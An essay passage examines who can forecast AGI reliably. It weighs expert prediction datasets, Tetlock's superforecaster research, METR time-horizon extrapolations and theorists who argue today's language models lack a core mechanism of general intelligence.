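Yudkowsky suspects that most forecasters have no model. At a conference, he heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively replied. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other doubted that AI would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI was then scoring 50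 to 60%, and a few months later a new result reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky argues that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about what will be impossible in ten. Long-range confidence can sometimes be justified without short-range knowledge. A climate scientist can be sure that July will be warmer than January without knowing next Tuesday's weather, because she knows why the seasons change and has seen many Julys. The panel would have needed a comparable reason for its confidence, and Yudkowsky heard none.

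### Ninety-five predictions and a mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at what forecasters predicted. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if the forecaster named one, and the median if the source reported several experts' opinions.

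Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. The experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had looked about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no group stood out and that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

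They also tested a popular joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die. Only 12 of these predictions put AI's arrival within five years of that date, so the data don't support the joke.

Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had probably treated the entry "expert authority" as a label for experts. That entry came from a column recording how each forecaster had reached the prediction. It seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this entry.

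Many people therefore ended up in the wrong group, and some in both. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted once as an expert and once as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, whose theory of intelligence appeared earlier, was classed as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Given these errors, it is not very surprising that the two groups made similar predictions.

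Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but said that three other arguments still stood: expert predictions disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area should be very hard to develop.

The disagreement remained when Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation. Of the predictions from AI researchers, 27% were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% were for more than 75 years ahead. The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, and no prediction could yet have succeeded. The failures show that some forecasters were too early, but not how many of the others will be right.

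The evidence no longer supports the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions about AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses an edited version of the same data and finds that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2051 for AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, and a difference between groups doesn't show which group is right. Still, if AGI arrives anywhere near the dates that Hassabis and Legg now give, the outsiders' median will have been about fifty years further off than the researchers'.

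AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people forecasting before and after 2000 thought human-level AI was about the same number of years away. If forecasters had been tracking real progress towards a fixed date, the later ones should have expected a shorter wait. They may have learned that the problem was harder than their predecessors had thought, or they may have been choosing a wait that felt reasonable.

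### A question without a field

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a different reason for thinking there were no experts. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he argued that no field was devoted to forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Such a forecast might require comparing AI models with brains, estimating the cost of training much larger models, judging whether economic growth could become explosive, and finding out how wrong earlier enthusiasts had been. These tasks belong to neuroscience, AI, economics and history, and no job or qualification covers them all.

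Karnofsky objected in particular to relying only on AI researchers. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. An oil company knows a lot about how much oil it can extract and at what cost, but to forecast the climate it would also need to know what other industries will do, what governments will allow and how the atmosphere will respond. It would have a financial interest in the forecast too.

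The comparison fits forecasts of AI's effects on society better than forecasts of when the technology will exist. No single oil company has much influence over the world's temperature, but a handful of AI companies could largely determine when AGI arrives, and their staff know what the companies plan. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that some of this knowledge is valuable and hard to get elsewhere. Karnofsky accepts that the companies have some of the relevant knowledge.

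He did not conclude that people should refuse to forecast. He gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. For these figures he drew on a series of technical reports, and specialists in the relevant subjects had reviewed most of the main ones. He also did not think governments and others should wait for a mature field to form, since transformative AI might arrive first. He added that if people ignored every idea that lacked an expert consensus, no new idea could become accepted, even a true one.

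Several organisations have since taken up this work. The research group Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and performance, METR measures what AI systems can do, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts from the same people over time. They have made it much easier to see when a forecaster is wrong about the near future.

These bodies don't yet amount to the kind of field Karnofsky described. He wrote of sceptics who would be satisfied only by hundreds or thousands of experts who criticise one another's work and agree about as well as climate scientists do. Far fewer people forecast AGI for a living, and they agree much less. A larger field would bring more scrutiny, but it would not give forecasters more cases of AGI to learn from. Karnofsky thought that forecasting transformative AI was more like predicting an election than like academic political science, but election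 forecasters get a new election to learn from every few years.

### What specialists knew about flight and fission

Since nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI, Yudkowsky looks at what specialists expected of earlier technologies. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one in Chicago. Yudkowsky argues that if even these men couldn't foresee their own breakthroughs, others had little chance of doing so. He says a technology arrives when the leading project is ready, and most specialists know much less than the people on that project. He adds that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.

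Other records from the time make both men look better informed. Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, in which he accepted a medal and made fun of himself as a prophet. His September 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), is a better guide to what he knew. He told them that a flying machine needed wings, an engine, and a way to balance and steer. People had largely solved the first two problems, he said, and once they solved the third, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He thought the third problem had lasted so long because nobody could get enough practice. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

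Wright was too optimistic about wings, since his own glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. But he knew which problem mattered most, and he was working on it. His mechanism judgement was good, even though his forecast of fifty years was very bad. Most people were further from the truth. Orville later recalled that they generally thought flight was impossible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*.

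Fermi's estimate also looks more reasonable in context. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 the recent discovery that uranium could be split seemed to offer a way to produce one. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Szilard took the idea to Isidor Rabi, who took it to Fermi. Fermi first responded "Nuts!", but when Rabi pressed him, he put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Rabi did not consider 10% a remote chance for something that might kill them.

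A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron to split others. One physicist recalls on Web of Stories that at the end of January nobody knew whether this happened. Fermi was guessing the result of an experiment that no one had done. His 10% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.81, but one bad score doesn't show that he was a bad forecaster, and he knew which measurement would settle the question. Someone who trusted the most eminent physicist would still have been misled, because Fermi was more prestigious than Rabi, who was more prestigious than Szilard, and Fermi was the most dismissive of the three.

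Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Yudkowsky says this was about fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with accelerated particles, which used far more energy than it released. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the time, and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. Rutherford was right about the method he knew. An AI researcher who says today's methods can't produce AGI may be right too, but that would reveal little about when someone will find a better method.

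Yudkowsky chose technologies that came sooner than specialists expected. The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data show that people who forecast AI have also expected it too soon. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" about flight when it was that far off, and he concludes only that hardly anyone can predict the timing of such breakthroughs more than a year or two ahead. A few selected examples can't prove this, but they fit it better than the stronger claim that specialists knew no more than anyone else, which they don't fit.

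### Unreliable, but not equally so

Some opinions on AGI can be better than others even if nobody can forecast it reliably, though people often infer from unreliable forecasting that all opinions are equally good. Suppose that AGI arrives by 2040, and that one forecaster had given this a 40% chance and another 5%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.36 and about 0.90. Neither looks like much of an expert, since someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25, but the second forecaster was far more wrong than the first.

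Where evidence is weak, nobody may be reliable, but some methods may still be better than others. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies that compared the judgement of professionals, mostly in psychology and medicine, with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too. They did better largely because they used weak evidence consistently, while people given the same evidence twice often reach different conclusions.

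The claim that all AGI forecasters are equally unreliable requires evidence that experts forecast no better than non-experts, as well as evidence that both groups are unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of the two groups seemed to show that experts did no better, but Grace's correction removed that result.

Armstrong and Sotala did not think the experts' failures made laypeople more credible. In their view, outsiders' forecasts have all the same problems, and we have no reason to trust outsiders in the first place. An expert may know something that would repair a weak step in their argument, but an outsider's argument has to be judged only on what it says. They suggest imagining that someone quite different wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it seems any less convincing.

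Doubt about experts is also no reason to assume that AGI is far away. "Nobody knows" is a common reply to people who expect AGI within a few years, but it counts just as much against those who are sure that it will take decades. Someone who takes it seriously should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, including some that are uncomfortably close. Deciding how much probability to put on each date still takes judgement, and some people may be better at that than others even if they know less about AI.

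## The view that forecasting skill matters more than AI knowledge

On questions about AGI, some people would rather consult a forecaster with a proven record than an AI researcher without one. They regard forecasting as a separate skill and think that knowledge of a subject beyond the basics helps very little. Most of their evidence comes from politics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years checking experts' predictions against events.

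### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock published his results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that he recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved forecasting. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, an economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. The experts divided ten points among the answers according to how likely they thought each was. They made about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the number as more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three ratings separately.

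Jason Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but barely did better than someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Simply predicting that recent trends would continue worked slightly better than the average expert, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

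Gardner and Tetlock conclude that in politics and economics, knowledge beyond about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist* adds almost nothing to forecasting accuracy, even for a Nobel laureate. People below that level do worse. Tetlock tested undergraduates at Berkeley, and their forecasts were far less accurate than the experts'. His study therefore supports relying on well-informed generalists, but not on people who know nothing about the subject. It may also be a little unfair to the experts. Jason Collins cites Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's questions were hard and the possible answers all sensible, so nobody could lose points for an absurd forecast, such as economic growth of a million per cent.

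The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their qualifications. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, because they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere, and others foxes, because they drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves. Foxes forecast better and were better at changing their minds. When events surprised them, they moved 59% as far as their own earlier odds implied they should, while hedgehogs moved 19%. According to CXO Advisory's notes on the book, hedgehogs who were experts did especially badly on long-term questions.

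An AI researcher who has spent a career on one method and expects it to lead all the way to AGI sounds like a hedgehog, and so does one who is certain that it can't. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock writes that science rewards people for stubbornly reducing complicated things to simple ones, which is close to the opposite of what makes a good forecaster. But a researcher can still be a fox, since specialists don't all think alike.

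Foxes tend to overestimate probabilities more than other experts when they imagine detailed scenarios, which is how people often forecast AGI. When Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he divided the same question into many sub-scenarios, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. Each sub-scenario seemed plausible by itself. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

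### Superforecasters and their methods

In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a four-year forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, usually between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited volunteers, scored their forecasts, and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters.

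Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the details of the case. They update often as new evidence arrives, but usually by small amounts, according to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, asked the superforecaster Dan Mayland how he had estimated the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. Mayland first checked what the question counted as a driverless car and whether that definition might change. The share at the end of 2024 was 0.27%, and he judged that it was doubling every year. Three doublings gave him 2.2% for 2027, and three more gave 17.3% for 2030. He then imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong, either because regulators were more relaxed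 than he expected or because an accident had turned them against the cars. The median forecast among experts on the same panel was 7.3% for 2027, and Mayland suspected that the experts had paid too little attention to factories and regulators.

Averaging several people's forecasts also improves accuracy, because their mistakes partly cancel out. In Tetlock's earlier study, the foxes' average forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because hedgehogs make extreme mistakes in different directions. A group of stubborn AI researchers with opposing theories might therefore produce a good average forecast. But averaging can't remove a bias they all share, such as the optimism that may have drawn them into AI.

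Combining forecasts may deserve some of the credit that superforecasters get. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally attributed one of the Good Judgment Project's successes to superforecasters, but was later changed to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts. The paper also points out that top forecasters vary a lot. In another tournament, one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team.

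### Extending a trend

Because a simple rule beat Tetlock's average expert, some people trust measured trends more than anyone's intuition, including a superforecaster's. Sarma and colleagues at RAND think some trends, such as growth in computing power and investment, are informative. They trust test scores less, because models often reach the top of the scale on a leading test within two years of its release.

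METR's time horizon is the trend people most often extrapolate towards AGI. METR estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, mostly by timing them, and has AI models try the same tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

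If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then after *t* days it will be

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *D* is the number of days it takes to double. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late November 2025, at 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 31 times as long. Since 2⁵ is 32, the horizon has to double about five times to get there. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about 8.6 doublings. METR gives three doubling times, depending on which models it includes:

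| Models included | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | Late 2027 |

Only the choice of row takes judgement, and it moves the date for year-long tasks by two and a half years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes making that choice. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Soon afterwards, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she decided that she had been much too conservative.

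Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in Faster, Please. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at the three rates in the table gives about 10, 13 and 19 hours for that month. The two slower rates look too slow, but the measurements are too imprecise to rule them out. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

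The doublings may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the past growth may have been easy to achieve. On the other hand, METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up suggests that a constant rate could also be too slow.

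To turn any of these dates into a forecast of AGI, a forecaster has to assume that an AI able to do very long software tasks, with clear instructions and automatic marking, could also do most other cognitive work. The forecaster also has to decide how long those tasks must be. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the recent pace as a sign that AGI is about three years away, even though it expects the pace to slow. METR itself warns that a horizon of eight hours would not let AI automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

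Recent evidence counts against the assumption, at least for now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By METR's measure, models had exceeded a 50% success rate on much longer tasks months earlier.

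If real work always lags METR's tasks by the same factor, AGI will come later but not by much. An eightfold lag, for example, would require three more doublings of the horizon, which take about 13 months at the middle rate. A growing lag would be a bigger problem. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the lag is growing, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But those are only a few months of data from one company. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and October, from 23%.

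### Objections from politics, precedent and ignorance of AI

Superforecasters earned their name on questions about politics, most of which resolved within a year. Forecasting AGI may require looking decades ahead, and their usual caution about change might make those forecasts less accurate. In his Wharton interview, Tetlock said people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A forecaster who has learned to expect things to stay the same has corrected the first error but could be making the second one worse. Defenders can reply that foxes also did better than hedgehogs on long-term questions in Tetlock's first study, according to CXO Advisory. But neither group was very accurate, and none of those questions was about anything like AGI.

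Specialists also have more private information in AI than in politics. A newspaper reader can follow an election nearly as well as a professor can, but only people inside AI companies see unreleased models. Knowledge might therefore keep improving forecasts of AI well past the point where it stops helping in politics. METR's staff changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's internal data, which suggests that it does.

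Another objection is that base rates mislead when nothing similar has happened before. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it seems depends on what one compares it with. Superforecasters do forecast one-off events well. For AGI, however, the forecast depends largely on the choice of comparison. Someone who compares it with other technologies that enthusiasts promised within twenty years will expect a longer wait than someone who compares it with tests that AI was failing three years ago.

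Mayland faced this problem when Reynolds asked him whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. People had solved only one of the seven, and he reckoned the problems had been around for roughly a century on average, so the base rate was very low. But Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland gave that statement the most weight and put the probability at 40% by 2030. The median forecast was 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts.

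For this question, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. If the institute accepts one by 2030 and a panel of mathematicians agrees that AI's part was essential, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.36, and a forecast at either median will score about 0.63. Otherwise he will score 0.16 and the medians about 0.04. Mayland moved away from the base rate mainly because he trusted someone who knew more than he did. Judging how far to trust specialists is a forecasting skill, but forecasters can use it only if there are specialists to listen to.

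Some superforecasters also know little about AI. The 33 who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of their predictions about computing power had already proved wrong. Forecasters can remedy this by learning the subject. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030 when they answered in 2023. Their forecasts had become considerably earlier since 2022. Their knowledge of AI may explain why they expected AGI sooner than the tournament's superforecasters did, but so may the release of ChatGPT between the two sets of forecasts, or the fact that people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to study it.

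The other remedy is to combine forecasters with specialists. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, and its organisers can compare the two groups' reasons as well as their forecasts. Specialists could tell forecasters which technical obstacles are serious, and forecasters could ask how often specialists have been right about such obstacles before. This remedy relies on specialists' knowledge, so anyone who recommends it has to reject the strongest version of the view, that AI knowledge hardly matters.

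### Evidence that would count against the view

The view would be less plausible if AI researchers consistently beat superforecasters on the same questions about AI, given the same information, and less plausible still if the researchers' lead grew on longer-range questions. It would also be less plausible if the best political forecasters were no better than average at forecasting AI, since that would mean the skill doesn't transfer. If a simple trend line beat both groups, the forecasters' judgement would be adding nothing to the data. Even repeated ties, like the one on the Millennium Prize Problems, would count somewhat against the view, because people who hold it should expect the superforecasters to win.

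## The view that only a theory of general intelligence qualifies anyone

Superforecasters and AI researchers both reason mostly from existing AI. A fourth group thinks AGI will work differently, because general intelligence depends on some mechanism that today's systems lack. In their view, years of practice with those systems teach people little about what this mechanism could do or how soon someone will find it. In 1900, the best airship builders knew a lot about engines, fabric and wind, but that didn't make them good judges of what wings could do.

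The argument fails if today's methods turn out to be enough for AGI, or if AGI needs something new but most of what researchers know still applies to it. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only who lacks expertise. A theorist who claims expertise also needs some reason to think his own theory is right.

### What today's AI might lack

A large language model (LLM) learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Companies then train it further by rewarding good answers, for example on maths problems that a computer can mark. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. Critics object to different parts of this process.

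Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to the reliance on text. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build what he calls world models. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a world model predicts the result of an action, so a machine that has one can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions and choosing the best. LeCun wants such models to learn from video, sound and scientific data, which are much messier than text. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* explains that the models should ignore unpredictable detail. For example, a robot about to knock over a glass needs to predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

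Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, thinks that LLMs use the wrong learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points to the human cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with this one design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has worked out yet, and that LLMs make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. He expects AGI to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can, without anyone developing it further for the job.

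Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding work on reinforcement learning, called LLMs a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said they learn to imitate what a person would say, not to predict what would happen. He wants machines to learn as animals do, by acting, seeing the result and adjusting, for as long as they run.

François Chollet's objection is about efficiency. Since 2019 he has tested AI with ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this from two or three examples. Chollet thinks AI needs to search for a short program that explains the examples, with a neural network guiding the search.

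Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang belong to a research community that has held AGI conferences since 2008, years before chatbots made the term famous. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. His system, NARS, uses a logic that attaches a measure of the evidence to each belief, and it can revise any belief after new experience. Goertzel combines neural networks, logic and other methods in one system. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that he and others have also given their systems a workspace. This idea comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain handles routine tasks automatically but needs awareness for new tasks that no single part can manage.

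Each of these people has said or implied something that events could prove wrong:

| Who | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No "country of geniuses in a data center" next year (said in June 2026) | End of 2027 |
| Byrnes | LLMs will never found a company and take it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help | None |
| Sutton | Systems that learn from their own experience will overtake systems trained mainly on human text | None |
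| Chollet | Until AGI arrives, people will be able to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI | None |
| Goertzel | Human-level AGI is plausible within three to eight years (said in 2024) | 2032 |
| Wang | A system that stops learning when its training ends will not be generally intelligent (implied by his definition) | None |

LeCun's phrase, quoted in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), comes from Dario Amodei, who uses it to describe millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners. Only LeCun and Goertzel offer a date. A single success would refute Byrnes, but he could be wrong and still go unrefuted for decades.

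### An experiment nobody has run

Byrnes has also made a prediction about continual learning that researchers could test now. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most LLMs can't do this. Someone who explains a topic to a model and returns the next day will normally have to explain it again. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

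LLMs can take in a lot of new material within a single conversation, and optimists hope that longer conversations will make up for fixed weights. In a debate below his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training an LLM on text with no trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices), then giving it linear algebra textbooks to consult and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He strongly predicts that the LLM would fail.

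His reason is how LLMs produce text. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the model passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks that a whole subject of this kind needs more steps than the layers allow. For the next token, the model starts again with the same weights and understands the textbooks no better than before. A human student wouldn't understand them at first either, but her brain would change over several weeks until they made sense.

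One critic replied that the model can write notes to itself. For example, once it has worked out that a matrix is a way of transforming space, it can write that down for its early layers to use as a starting point. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in one pass. The critic conceded that current models would fail the test, but thought that reinforcement learning might teach future ones to write explanations that suit their own early layers. He also suspected that AI could automate AI research without learning anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to that model. Another commenter pointed to work by the company Sakana, which trains one network to turn a document into an instant update to an LLM's weights. Byrnes didn't accept this as real continual learning.

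The test resembles the one Hassabis proposed with general relativity, although Byrnes's version is easier because the textbooks already contain the new ideas. It also poses a problem for the view that experience with LLMs is irrelevant to AGI. Byrnes's argument depends on how many layers a model has, what passes between them and what further training could teach it to do, so the people who build LLMs are best placed to find a mistake in it.

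### The AAAI survey

Many academics share the theorists' doubts. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of its community with 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

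Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reported the question in roughly these terms. TechSpot described it more narrowly, as a question about adding computing power and data to current models. Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun, who had said that just scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. But LeCun's world models are neural networks too, and a respondent who rejected "current approaches" may have meant something quite different.

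Many respondents wanted a return to symbolic AI, in which programmers write down rules and facts for a machine to reason with. Asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarises this as most members wanting a heavy dose of the older kind of AI. However, respondents chose their topics, and only slightly over 55% chose reasoning. If all of them answered this question, about 160 people said at least half, a third of all respondents. People who work on symbolic reasoning were probably more likely to choose the topic. AAAI gives a similar warning about its questions on robots, which 31% answered.

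Even a perfectly representative vote would be weak evidence about whether another method will work, because researchers would be comparing a method they know with one they don't. Someone who has spent twenty years on logical reasoning knows what LLMs get wrong by the standards of logic, but may not know which of those errors better training will remove. Someone who trains LLMs knows that, but has little idea what a working version of Wang's or Byrnes's system could do. Polling more people with the same gap in their knowledge doesn't fill it, and most of them will have read the same papers.

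AAAI's own report gives an example of how badly experts in the AI of their day can misjudge what comes next. It says that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain English instructions, such as to answer as a wise and peaceful person might. Companies now do this routinely. The report adds that AI researchers had learned to avoid speculating about the future after earlier promises went wrong, and left the subject to philosophers and others.

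The result also depends on which specialists one asks. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. These people may have chosen their work because they expected this.

The panel's reasons are more useful than its 76% vote, since nobody can check whether that percentage was right. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel identified, including those in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning. Anyone can test whether new models improve in these areas.

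### The case that today's models are early AGI

The doubt about narrow training was easy to understand when AI researchers built one program to play Go and another to recognise faces. Today a single model can write software, prove theorems, discuss a contract and interpret a photograph. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that leading models were already AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. If they are right, the people who build LLMs have been studying AGI for years, just as the engineers who maintained ENIAC were studying general-purpose computers.

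Whether one accepts this view depends partly on what one means by "general". Today's models are general in the sense that they can do a wide range of things, but the theorists mean that a system can learn whatever it turns out to need, as a person can. A model trained on text about every trade may do well in all of them and still be unable to learn a new one on the job. Range probably matters more for predicting which jobs AI will take over soon, since most work consists of things people have done before. But if the question is whether AI could run a company or found a science by itself, the ability to learn matters more.

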